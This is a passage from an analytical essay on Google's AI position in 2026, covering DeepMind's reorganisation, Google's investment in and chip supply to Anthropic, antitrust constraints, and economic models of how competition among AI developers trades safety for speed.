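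Google had also started to change its release schedule. In July, Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* described the company's move to monthly releases as an admission that a cycle of six months or a year was too slow. In the autumn, Google stopped waiting to launch a model in every product at once. It released Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber defenders first while it continued to test the model's safeguards, according to Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026). Paying subscribers and developers got Carbon 13 days later, and Search got a different, faster model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Slow releases may well have held Google back in earlier years, but by the second half of 2026 the company had largely worked around the problem.

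### The changes of August 2026

On August 5 Google announced that Kavukcuoglu would take over running DeepMind from Hassabis, who would become its chair. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions. Hassabis also became chief scientist of Alphabet and continued to run its drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs. Dean and Vinyals left to found a start-up. Most of DeepMind's staff learned of the changes only when they became public. Alphabet's shares fell 4% that day.

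Noam Shazeer, who quit Google in 2021 over its refusal to release LaMDA, has left again. In June, an interview with Vinyals on the Chinese site ifeng, *对话Gemini负责人* (2026), still named Shazeer as one of Gemini's three leaders. The Financial Times journalist Stephen Morris interviewed Kavukcuoglu in November, in a piece that appeared in Arabic as *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*. Morris lists Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals among the veterans who left after the summer reorganisation, but does not say when Shazeer left or where he went. Gemini therefore lost all three of its technical leaders within a few months.

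The reorganisation dealt most directly with the problem of too many leaders. Kavukcuoglu had already been moving towards this position. In 2025 Pichai made him Google's chief AI architect, to build Gemini into the company's products, and he moved from London to the headquarters in Mountain View. He has kept that post, which lets him help settle disputes over TPUs between DeepMind and the rest of Google. One person told Reuters that senior leaders at Google Cloud expected his promotion to ease their tensions with DeepMind over chips.

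It also brought DeepMind closer to Google's commercial side. Hassabis had pursued a wider range of research than Google's rivals did, and Reuters reported in 2025 that he had worked against some projects that could have brought in revenue. His allies at Google deny that he neglected the business. At a staff meeting on August 6, the two men said that several non-technical teams would move from DeepMind to the main company. Several AI product teams had already moved into DeepMind. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* (2026), describes DeepMind as a research laboratory turned AI product factory.

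Some staff were anxious about this. Three people told Reuters that researchers under some of the departing leaders had unusual freedom to do work unrelated to Gemini, and Google did not immediately say what would happen to them. If that work ends, Gemini should get more chips and attention, but Google may be less likely to invent something as important as the transformer.

### What had changed when Google recovered

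Argon appeared eight weeks after the reorganisation, but Kavukcuoglu himself does not credit the new management. He told Morris that nothing big had suddenly changed and that Google had chosen the right investments six or seven months earlier. That puts the decisions in April or May, around the time of Brin's town hall and the new coding team. His account makes technical sense because a large model takes months to train and test.

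Kavukcuoglu has an interest in this version of events, since he was already overseeing Gemini in the spring. But there is some independent evidence that Google's models had improved at coding before the reorganisation could have had much effect. Gemini 3.8 Flash came out in early September, when the new structure was four weeks old. It passed about 74% of runs on DeepSWE, which tests whether coding agents can turn a short request into a working change to existing software. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did equally well at five times the cost.

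A harder problem for the argument from structure is that Google's structure stayed the same, so it can't by itself explain why the company led in one season and trailed in the next. Five of Reuters' sources said that Kavukcuoglu had taken charge of model development more than a year before August 2026, so he was in charge when Gemini 3 took the lead, when Google fell to tenth place, and when it recovered. Google shared its TPUs among the same three groups throughout, and it had the same large set of technical leaders in November 2025 as in the spring of 2026.

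Google had trained Gemini from the start on images and video as well as text, which helped put it ahead in generating images and video. In 2026, however, customers and rivals increasingly cared about agents that write software, where Google was weaker. During the bad months, executives including Pichai continued to say that Google was at the frontier in areas such as video generation.

Demand for chips was also rising quickly. Dividing computing power among three claimants does little harm when there is nearly enough for everyone, but when cloud orders double in a quarter, each extra experiment on a Pro model has to displace other work, and disagreements among project leaders matter more.

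Part of Google's decline may also have been ordinary leapfrogging. If three developers are about equally good and release new models at different times, each will lead about a third of the time and look slow for the rest. This would explain a few weeks in second or third place, like Neon's in late November, but probably not seven months without a new flagship and a fall to tenth place.

The most plausible version of the structural argument is therefore that Google can build a leading model once it has decided what to build, but has been slow to move people and chips to a new priority. It was slow with chatbots before 2023 and again with coding. Both times it changed course after a rival's success alarmed its leaders, and Brin came back to push the change through. Two episodes could still be a coincidence, and the second delay was much shorter than the first.

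Reuters' sources were right that Google had problems, but other observers concluded far too much from them. In August the research firm SemiAnalysis said that Gemini was finished and that DeepMind was no longer a leading laboratory. Gemini researchers told Morris that they had pinned the report up at their desks as motivation. Google was back at the top of the index two months after the report was published.

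### Whether Google's advantages make a lag short

Google launched Gemini 3 almost exactly three years after the launch of ChatGPT. After losing the lead again in spring 2026, it needed about half a year to catch up. Its chips, money and enormous number of users all helped in different ways.

Kavukcuoglu stresses Google's advantage in chips. Google designs its TPUs, data centres, models and products together, and it released four new TPU systems in one year, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026). This must lower its costs. But the chips help Gemini only when DeepMind gets to use them, and the better they are, the more outside customers want them. Google supplies TPUs to Anthropic, whose models it was trying to catch up with.

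Money is slower to take effect. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reported that in July Alphabet raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from $190 billion to about $205 billion. Data centres take so long to build that little of that money can have helped Argon or Carbon, but it should matter more for the models of 2027 and 2028. Investors are not sure the spending is worth it, and in October they took half a trillion dollars off Alphabet's market value in one day.

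Kavukcuoglu attributes much of the recent acceleration to Google's models helping to improve their successors. Google similarly said that teams of AI agents had repeatedly tested and refined Gemini 3.8 Flash. If this is right, a developer that has fallen behind can speed up all its later work by fixing its coding model, which would fit four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks. But OpenAI and Anthropic use their models in the same way, so the method may speed everyone up without helping Google gain on them. Outsiders also cannot check how much of the improvement came from this method.

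Google's large user base lets it profit quickly from a good model. In November it put Hydrogen into Search worldwide, which it called its biggest model upgrade to Search so far. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that Neon had set daily records for use in the Gemini app and in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, but he would not give user numbers or market shares, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). The users also help Google's researchers. Kavukcuoglu said in 2025 that for all Google's own testing, nothing could replace "hundreds of millions of users testing something in many different ways".

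Distribution does much less to help a company build a better model, and it may reduce the urgency of doing so. The Gemini app had 650 million monthly users when Gemini 3 came out, and it reached a billion in October 2026. Most of that growth came while Google's models were falling behind or Google had yet to release their successors. People who want help with an email or a holiday plan may not notice that another company's model writes better software, and many of them came across Gemini on a phone or in a Google product they already used. A start-up that fell to tenth place would probably have lost customers and had trouble raising money within months. Google could withstand the fall, so its leaders had to notice the problem from test results and rivals' successes before it appeared in their own sales.

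## Investing in rivals and supplying them instead of fighting them

Google makes money when one of its main rivals does well. It owns part of Anthropic, rents it chips to train and run Claude, and keeps a fee when Google Cloud's customers buy access to Claude. Amazon has a similar arrangement with Anthropic, and Microsoft has one with OpenAI. An incumbent with such ties loses less money by falling behind, which may weaken its motive to catch up.

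### What Google owns and what it sells

Google held about 13.4% of Anthropic's shares when the company went public on November 19, 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026). At the offer price of $83 a share, that stake was worth about $147 billion. Google had invested roughly $23 billion by October and had promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

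Google's percentage is lower if we count the shares that Anthropic may have to issue to employees and holders of its notes. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) values the company at about $1.1 trillion without those shares and $1.5 trillion with them. Google's existing shares are about 10% of the larger figure.

Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. In 2025, Android Police's *Court documents show Google is heavily invested in AI startup Anthropic* reported that Google owned 14%, could not go above 15%, and had no right to appoint a director or send an observer to board meetings. Google therefore can't use its shares to make Anthropic compete less, but they give Google a reason to compete less itself, because it bears part of any loss it inflicts on Anthropic. The economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop separated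 these two effects in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000), and showed that a stake with no control can still lead the investor to compete less aggressively.

Google's supply contract with Anthropic is larger than its investment in the company. Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, according to the amended prospectus of November 2 (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). If Anthropic's usage falls short of that amount, it must pay the difference. The minimum averages about $16.5 billion a year, or 13% of Google Cloud's annualized third-quarter revenue.

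Reports give other figures for this contract. A draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September put the minimum at $111.1 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. In May, The Information reported a commitment of $200 billion over five years, a figure that Search Engine Journal repeats. No such commitment appears in the published accounts of the filing. But Anthropic expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on TPUs that Google and other suppliers will deliver from 2028 to 2031, so the $200 billion may include some of that.

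Not all of Anthropic's spending on TPUs goes to Google. Broadcom, which helps design the chips, leases them directly to Anthropic for about $161.2 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes instead of cash. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the interest on these notes is added to the debt each quarter.

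### Amazon and Microsoft have gone further

| | Google and Anthropic | Amazon and Anthropic | Microsoft and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | 13.4%, November 2026 | 14.6%, November 2026, plus convertible notes | about 27%, October 2025 |
| Value of stake | about $147 billion | about $161 billion | about $135 billion |
| Money invested or promised | about $23 billion invested, up to $20 billion more promised | about $18 billion invested, up to $15 billion more promised | about $13 billion promised |
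| Developer's agreed spending on the investor's cloud | at least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | at least $110 billion, to April 2036 | $250 billion, agreed in October 2025 |

Amazon's financial interest in Anthropic is greater than its shares suggest. It would own 23.8% of the company if it converted all its notes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon has kept to an ownership limit that it could have waived. The remaining $15 billion of Amazon's funding comes in $5 billion instalments, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic must reach set levels of computing capacity to receive them. Amazon also trains its own models, but because a chatbot can't replace its warehouses, it has less to fear from Claude than Google does.

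Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI shows how a contract can slow an incumbent. Their early agreement let Microsoft use OpenAI's models but restricted its own pursuit of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work. The two companies lifted that restriction in October 2025, when they also agreed on the stake and cloud spending shown in the table. OpenAI has sold more shares since then, so Microsoft's percentage has probably fallen. Microsoft now also supplies OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which owes it at least $44.9 billion for cloud services between November 2026 and 2033. Microsoft therefore receives income from whichever of the two is ahead.

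The three cloud companies also sell Claude to their own customers, keeping a fee and passing the rest of the payment to Anthropic. Those sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, Hindustan Times reported. Anthropic's fees to its sales partners, including the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion from the first half of 2025.

### When it pays to leave a rival alone

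Suppose Google is considering an aggressive move against Anthropic, such as a deep price cut on its coding model. The move would add 4 to the profit from Google's own products. Anthropic would lose 20 in revenue and buy 10 less in chips from Google, so its profit would fall by 10. These numbers are invented, but the other two are close to the real ones. Google owns 14% of Anthropic and makes 35% on the chips. (Google Cloud's operating margin was 36% in the third quarter, going by the figures in Asianet Newsable.)

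4 − (0.14 × 10) − (0.35 × 10) = 4 − 1.4 − 3.5 = −0.9

In this example, Google would lose 0.9 on a move that would earn 4 for a company with no ties to Anthropic. It would lose two and a half times as much from lost chip sales as from the fall in the value of its stake. Neither loss alone would be enough to stop Google, and small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result.

| What changes | Loss through the stake | Loss on chips | Net result for Google |
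|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.4 | 3.5 | −0.9 |
| Google owns no stake | 0 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| Anthropic buys its chips elsewhere | 1.4 | 0 | +2.6 |
| Google finds other customers for half the chips | 1.4 | 1.75 | +0.85 |
| The move earns Google 6 | 1.4 | 3.5 | +1.1 |
| Google owns 27% | 2.7 | 3.5 | −2.2 |
| The chips are already installed and would sit idle, at a cost to Google of 80% of the lost rent | 1.4 | 8 | −5.4 |
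| Most of the harm falls on OpenAI, and Anthropic loses 3 and buys 3 less | 0.42 | 1.05 | +2.53 |

If a customer's chips sit idle, Google loses nearly all the rent, which is more than its average margin. The margin is lower because it counts the cost of building the data centre, which Google can't recover by switching the machines off. Idle chips were unlikely in late 2026, though, because Google Cloud had $514 billion of contracted work still to deliver at the end of June and DeepMind also wanted more chips. If Anthropic had given up some of its chips, Google could probably have put them to use quickly and lost very little. A glut of chips would give Google much more reason to protect its customer.

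Anthropic's contract also weakens the effect, at least for several years. Because Anthropic owes the minimum whether or not it uses the chips, Google could take some of Anthropic's customers and still collect the $121.3 billion. If Anthropic had to save money, it would presumably first cut spending on suppliers it can leave. Its agreement with SpaceX, for example, is worth up to $120.5 billion, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Google could still lose the orders above the minimum, including its share of the TPUs planned for 2028 to 2031. It would also lose part of the minimum if Anthropic ran out of money, but that looks unlikely for now, given how much cash Anthropic held after its stock-market debut.

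The last row of the table is probably the most relevant to Gemini as a whole. A better Gemini app takes users mainly from ChatGPT, and Google owns no comparable stake in OpenAI. Google's ties to Anthropic give it the most reason to hold back in coding and sales to businesses, where Claude is strongest. Yet Google competed hard there in the autumn of 2026, with Neon's strong coding scores and low price. Google might have cut prices even further without its stake in Anthropic.

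Dias's complaint that Google rents out chips it needs for its own coding models would apply even if Google had no wish to protect Anthropic. Google would face the same choice between renting out the chips and using them itself if the customer were a bank. The cost of using a chip for Gemini is the rent the highest bidder would have paid, and owning a share of that bidder changes this cost only slightly.

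### How these ties could help Gemini

The income from Anthropic can also help Google compete. At a 36% margin, the minimum of $16.5 billion a year would bring in about $6 billion in operating profit. That would pay for many researchers, but it is only about 3% of the $205 billion that Alphabet planned to spend on data centres and equipment in 2026. At the offer price, Google's stake had gained about $124 billion over the $23 billion, equal to 60% of that planned spending. But Anthropic's large shareholders generally have to wait up to a year to sell, and a sale on that scale could push the price down.

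Selling more TPUs should eventually make each one cheaper. If a new chip cost a hypothetical $2 billion to design, that would add $2,000 to the cost of each chip if Google made a million and $1,000 if it made two million. Anthropic's orders are large enough to affect this cost. Mint's *Anthropic inks deal with Google, Broadcom to secure AI chips* reported that Anthropic agreed in April 2026 to take about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027. Anthropic's engineers may also improve the chips for everyone by finding faults and writing software.

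These benefits arrive slowly, however. Anthropic says that TSMC, which manufactures advanced chips for most of the industry, has at times been unable to meet demand. When factories are already full, another large order makes the wait longer and doesn't lower the cost. Cheaper TPUs also help Claude as well as Gemini, so they help Google compete with companies that depend on Nvidia more than they help it compete with Anthropic.

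Google may also get earlier warning of a threat, because it can see how much computing power Anthropic orders and how much Claude its own cloud customers buy, months before either appears in a public report. An incumbent that tends to underestimate its rivals could use that information to correct its estimates. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that the cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". But contracts and internal rules may keep such information within Google Cloud, so people at DeepMind may not see it.

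Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic offers limited protection against losses in Search. Alphabet was worth about $3.49 trillion shortly before Anthropic went public. If Claude's success cut that by a tenth, Anthropic's value would have to rise by $2.6 trillion for Google's stake to make up the loss. That increase would more than triple Anthropic's value at the offer price. So Google still has good reason to fear a rival that replaces the search results page, even one it partly owns.

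### Apple and Meta made opposite choices

Apple responded to a delay in its AI work by buying technology from Google. In June 2024 it promised a much more capable version of its voice assistant, Siri, and in March 2025 it postponed the main features. In January 2026 the two companies announced a multi-year deal under which Apple will build its next generation of models on Gemini. Bloomberg had earlier reported a price of around $1 billion a year, which the companies did not confirm. For comparison, Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, according to documents from the government's antitrust case.

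Waiting was less risky for Apple than for Google because people need a device to use a chatbot. As long as they prefer an iPhone, Apple can let other companies pay to train models and then choose among those models. It could lose this advantage if a rival's assistant became the main reason to buy a different phone, or if someone built a popular device that didn't need apps.

Meta has spent heavily to compete directly. Its capital spending in 2025 was about $72 billion, while Apple, with twice the revenue, spent about $13 billion. Apple's figure excludes the computing power it rents from others. After developers received its Llama 4 models poorly in April 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive to lead a new AI laboratory. In the autumn of 2026, Meta was still behind the three leading developers overall.

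Meta had no large cloud business through which to earn money from other companies' models. It was also wary of depending on a rival's model. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, has written that Apple's control of the iPhone limited what Meta could build, and that he did not want the same thing to happen with AI.

Incumbency alone therefore predicts little about how a company responds. All five companies had large, profitable businesses when ChatGPT appeared. Microsoft moved within weeks by using OpenAI's technology, Google within months by using its own, and Apple waited for years. Amazon relied mainly on a supplier relationship, and Meta spent enormous sums without taking the lead. The differences make more sense given how a chatbot would affect each company's existing sales and how easily the company could profit from someone else's model. Google is unusual because a chatbot threatens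 its main business but helps its cloud business. Five companies are too few to test this explanation properly, and some of the differences surely depend on who was in charge.

### What antitrust law allows Google to do

The obvious way for an incumbent to deal with a promising entrant is to buy it, and Salant assumed such a sale was possible when he objected to the theory of pre-emption. But American competition law makes it difficult for a company with Google's record. The Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, including purchases of part of a company, but exempts shares held "solely for investment". A small stake with no votes and no board seat is therefore much easier to defend than a takeover, which probably helps explain why Google accepted those terms.

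That defence has limits. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the chemicals company du Pont had broken the law by holding 23% of General Motors, which bought paint and fabrics from it. The Court was concerned that du Pont's shares had won it orders that other suppliers might have received. Google similarly owns part of Anthropic, which buys its chips. But the cases differ because du Pont had votes and influence over General Motors, and because Anthropic also buys heavily from Amazon and from suppliers of Nvidia and AMD chips.

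The US government once tried to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default. That November, the Justice Department proposed remedies that included selling the Chrome browser and Google's investments in AI companies. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would hurt its ability to raise money. In March 2025, the department dropped the demand about AI investments and asked instead for advance notice of new ones.

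In his September 2025 decision on remedies, Mehta let Google keep Chrome but prohibited exclusive contracts for distributing Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. He also ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. Google may still pay a phone maker to install Gemini, but not to keep ChatGPT off the phone. The ban makes it harder for Google to use distribution to protect itself while its models are behind. The shared data could help an AI company build its own search engine.

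But the decision also showed that strong rivals can help an incumbent in court. Mehta gave the rise of AI chatbots as a reason for restraint, because they had begun to compete with Search as no ordinary search engine had. If Google had bought or driven out the leading entrants, it would have had a weaker case for keeping Chrome. Google appealed in January 2026 and the Justice Department filed its own appeal the following month, so the legal benefit of having strong rivals may continue to influence how Google treats them.

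Antitrust regulators have examined these partnerships. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's deals with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. They warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch clouds, leave other start-ups short of computing power and engineers, and give the investors sensitive information. They did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. Two months earlier, Britain's competition authority had decided not to pursue Google's partnership with Anthropic because it did not think Google had gained material influence over Anthropic.

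The deals have grown much larger since those reviews. Google had then invested about $3 billion in Anthropic, an eighth of its later total, and the $121.3 billion supply contract did not exist. Anthropic now tells investors that its ties to the cloud companies have attracted antitrust scrutiny and could attract more. If regulators stopped Google from investing in Anthropic or selling it chips, that might free Google to compete harder, but Anthropic would lose funding and computing power that it uses to compete with Google.

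## How competition shifts effort from safety to speed

Google's stake in Anthropic may make Google compete a little less hard. Competition regulators would normally call that a harm, but in frontier AI it could also have a benefit. A developer has limited staff and chips, and those it uses to make a model safe and test it can't be used to make the model more capable or release it sooner. That tradeoff is harder to accept when a rival may get ahead.

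Economists and AI researchers have built several models of the trade-off between safety and speed. They agree that competition can make developers less careful than a single developer would be, but disagree about whether a third competitor makes the problem worse and whether developers can escape it.

### A small model of the trade-off

In this invented example, n equal firms race to build the same product. Each puts a share x of its effort into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the total effort that all the firms put into speed, and the winner causes a disaster with probability equal to its own x. A firm benefits only if it wins and doesn't cause a disaster.

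If the other firms' speeds add up to S, a firm that chooses x has this chance of winning safely:

[x / (x + S)] × (1 − x)

More speed raises the first part and lowers the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the firm's best choice:

(1 − 2x)(x + S) = x(1 − x)

Because the firms are equal, they all end up with the same x, so S = (n − 1)x. Substituting this and cancelling an x leaves n(1 − 2x) = 1 − x, and therefore:

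x = (n − 1) / (2n − 1)

| Number of firms | Effort put into speed, and risk of disaster | Each firm's chance of winning safely |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 44% | 11% |

In this model, the risk approaches 50% as the number of firms grows. Most of the increase comes from the first rival, because a firm on its own has no need for speed. The second firm brings the risk to 33%, the third adds 7 percentage points, and the fourth and fifth together add only 4.

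Two firms could both do better by agreeing to slow down. If each put 10% of its effort into speed, each would have a 45% chance of winning safely. But one of them could then raise its effort on speed to 23%, which would improve its own chance to 54% and cut the other's to 27%. The other firm's best reply would be to put 30% of its effort into speed. After a few more rounds, both would be putting 33% into speed and would be worse off than under the agreement.

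### More teams, more enmity and more information

The best-known model of an AI race appears in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

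They also gave the teams a level of enmity, e. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster, and when e is 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds. The small model above has an enmity of 1, since losers get nothing. If a losing firm instead got half the value of the prize whenever its rival succeeded safely, the risk with two firms would fall from 33% to 20%.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following risks when μ is 2, meaning that differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

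| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race riskier here because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. Each of five equal teams will probably lose, so its carelessness is less likely to harm it. Enmity matters because a team has less to gain by beating a rival whose success it would accept.

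Safety also depends on what teams know about capability. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, has to choose a safety level that would suit an average team. This can happen even to a team that knows its budget and staff well, because it may not know how hard the problem is. Once teams learn their own capabilities, the weak ones see that they can win only by taking risks. If everyone can see everyone's capability, the leader's precautions depend on its lead over the second team. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% risk of disaster.

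However, when enmity is low and risk-taking matters much more than capability, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own. More teams can also reduce the risk. With μ at 5, enmity at 0.5 and teams that know only their own capability, the formulas give a risk of 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to be the best of five.

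*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) traced the information result to an extreme assumption in the 2013 model, that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager added chance, so that a small lead improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. In their model, a race is decisive if small leads have large effects on the odds.

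In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, information about rivals has two opposing effects. Two competitors may learn that they are nearly level and start cutting corners, or they may learn that they are far apart and relax. The first effect is stronger only when the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, public knowledge of capabilities usually makes the outcome safer. They also found that decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners brings a larger reward.

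They also dropped the assumption that only the winner's AI can do harm. The race is usually more dangerous if the loser's AI can do harm too, because losers tend to be the weaker competitors, which take fewer precautions, and because each competitor can rely on the other's precautions instead of taking its own.

This affects how much developers should reveal about their models. Independent tests already make the capabilities of released models close to public knowledge, and in the autumn of 2026 they showed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had similarly capable models. That is dangerous if the next lead will be decisive. If it won't be, the case for secrecy is weak, and hiding progress will also make it harder for developers to trust one another.

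### Why firms might race for a prize they expect to regret

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of what they call doom but slows the firm down. They find that splitting the industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed, so the same chips and engineers would produce a faster and more dangerous race if divided among five companies rather than two.

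They also found that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, firms race even though they can expect to lose by achieving it.

An example shows how that can be rational. Suppose success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, a catastrophe means a loss of 200 for every firm no matter who causes it, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. The winner's expected payoff is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, while a loser's is −0.4 × 200 = −80. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, but if someone is going to build it, each would much rather be the winner. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

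This reasoning depends on how much difference one firm's departure would make. With three equal firms in the example, each has an expected payoff of −60 from racing. A firm should therefore leave if its departure would cut the chance of catastrophe from 40% to below 30%, and stay otherwise. Outsiders should be suspicious when a developer assumes its own exit would change nothing, because that assumption is a convenient excuse for carrying on.

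*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by modeling AGI as an investment that each firm must decide when to make. It identifies a "suicide region" in which competition pushes firms to invest and deploy as fast as they can despite an expected loss. It also argues that well-designed legal liability could deter unsafe deployment.

In the Chicago model, if one firm can credibly commit to going slowly, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. According to UChicago Harris, this could explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, since a rule that binds everyone would relieve the pressure on each company. A cynic would say that executives risk little by asking for regulation when no law is likely to pass, and the model can't be used to distinguish between the two motives.

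More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms they can also lower the risk of doom, because each firm can devote more to safety. Above the critical market size, more resources raise the risk. Limiting computing power could therefore lower the risk in a crowded industry but raise it in a concentrated one.

### Whether a third competitor makes it worse

One of the three economists, Polborn, had earlier published a model in which extra competitors make the race safer (*Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, 2025). Each player in the model decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the competition that follows, but a catastrophe occurs if any player's restrictions are loose enough to cross a threshold that none of them knows.

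The players all settle on the level of restriction set by the one that most wants to win, even if some are much more worried than others. A cautious player gains nothing by being stricter than its rivals, because the danger depends on the least restrictive player and extra restrictions only weaken the cautious player's product.

When a player loosens its safety standards slightly, its chance of winning rises in proportion to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This factor is 0.25 with two players, 0.22 with three and 0.16 with five, so each player gains less from a little more risk as the number of players grows. An extra player who takes the same risk as the others adds no new danger. Two players are the worst case as long as the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe.

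The disagreement with the Chicago paper comes from different assumptions about the source of danger. Polborn introduces the model with the fear that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The bomb either could do that or it couldn't, so a second country testing an identical bomb would have added little risk. AI seems different to me because each developer trains its own models, which can go wrong in their own ways. On that view, a third developer adds danger even if it is no more careless than the first two.

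Both models imply that a single developer would be safer than two. This is an argument for letting some laboratories merge, but not a sufficient one, because a merger would also raise prices and concentrate power.

### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

These models show the direction of competition's effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) quantifies its size in one hypothetical scenario. The scenario covers the period between an AI that can automate the engineering of machine learning and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The danger grows as models become more capable and as they improve faster, but falls as safety research accumulates.

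At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan presents them as assumptions, not estimates, and then compares racing with a common rule that sets the same research share for all developers to maximise their combined payoff.

| Scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
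|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, but arriving early wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule comes close to halting capability research. It works by pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can catch up. If safety research made no progress and the other numbers stayed the same, delay would only expose the world to dangerous models for longer, and even a common rule would not slow development. The main result therefore depends on the assumption that extra months would produce useful safety knowledge.

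Gan gives three reasons for racing. The first is impatience, since money now is worth more than money later. The second, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that a catastrophe would hurt all three developers, so each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. The third is the contest for commercial leadership, since a head start improves a developer's odds of winning it.

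To compare them, Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25% is enough to make up for impatience. A racing developer needs about 8.3%, of which the hazard externality adds 0.5 points and the contest adds 7.5. (These percentages refer to cumulative hazard, which adds up the danger over the whole period and is not quite the same as a probability.)

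Gan got the 7.5 by assuming that racing developers would put half their compute into capability research, then calculating how strong the contest had to be to explain whatever part of that share the other two reasons could not. The figure is easy to overinterpret because Gan did not measure how strongly a head start affects commercial leadership. Gan acknowledges this in the paper.

Gan gets a better measure of each cause's effect on the chance of catastrophe by removing one at a time, though the result depends on the order. Removing the contest first cuts the chance from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction under the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first cuts it to 33%, leaving the contest to account for 39% of the total reduction. The two causes reinforce each other because a developer that ignores most of the danger will accept more of it for the same advantage.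 Averaging the two orders attributes 65% of the reduction to the contest.

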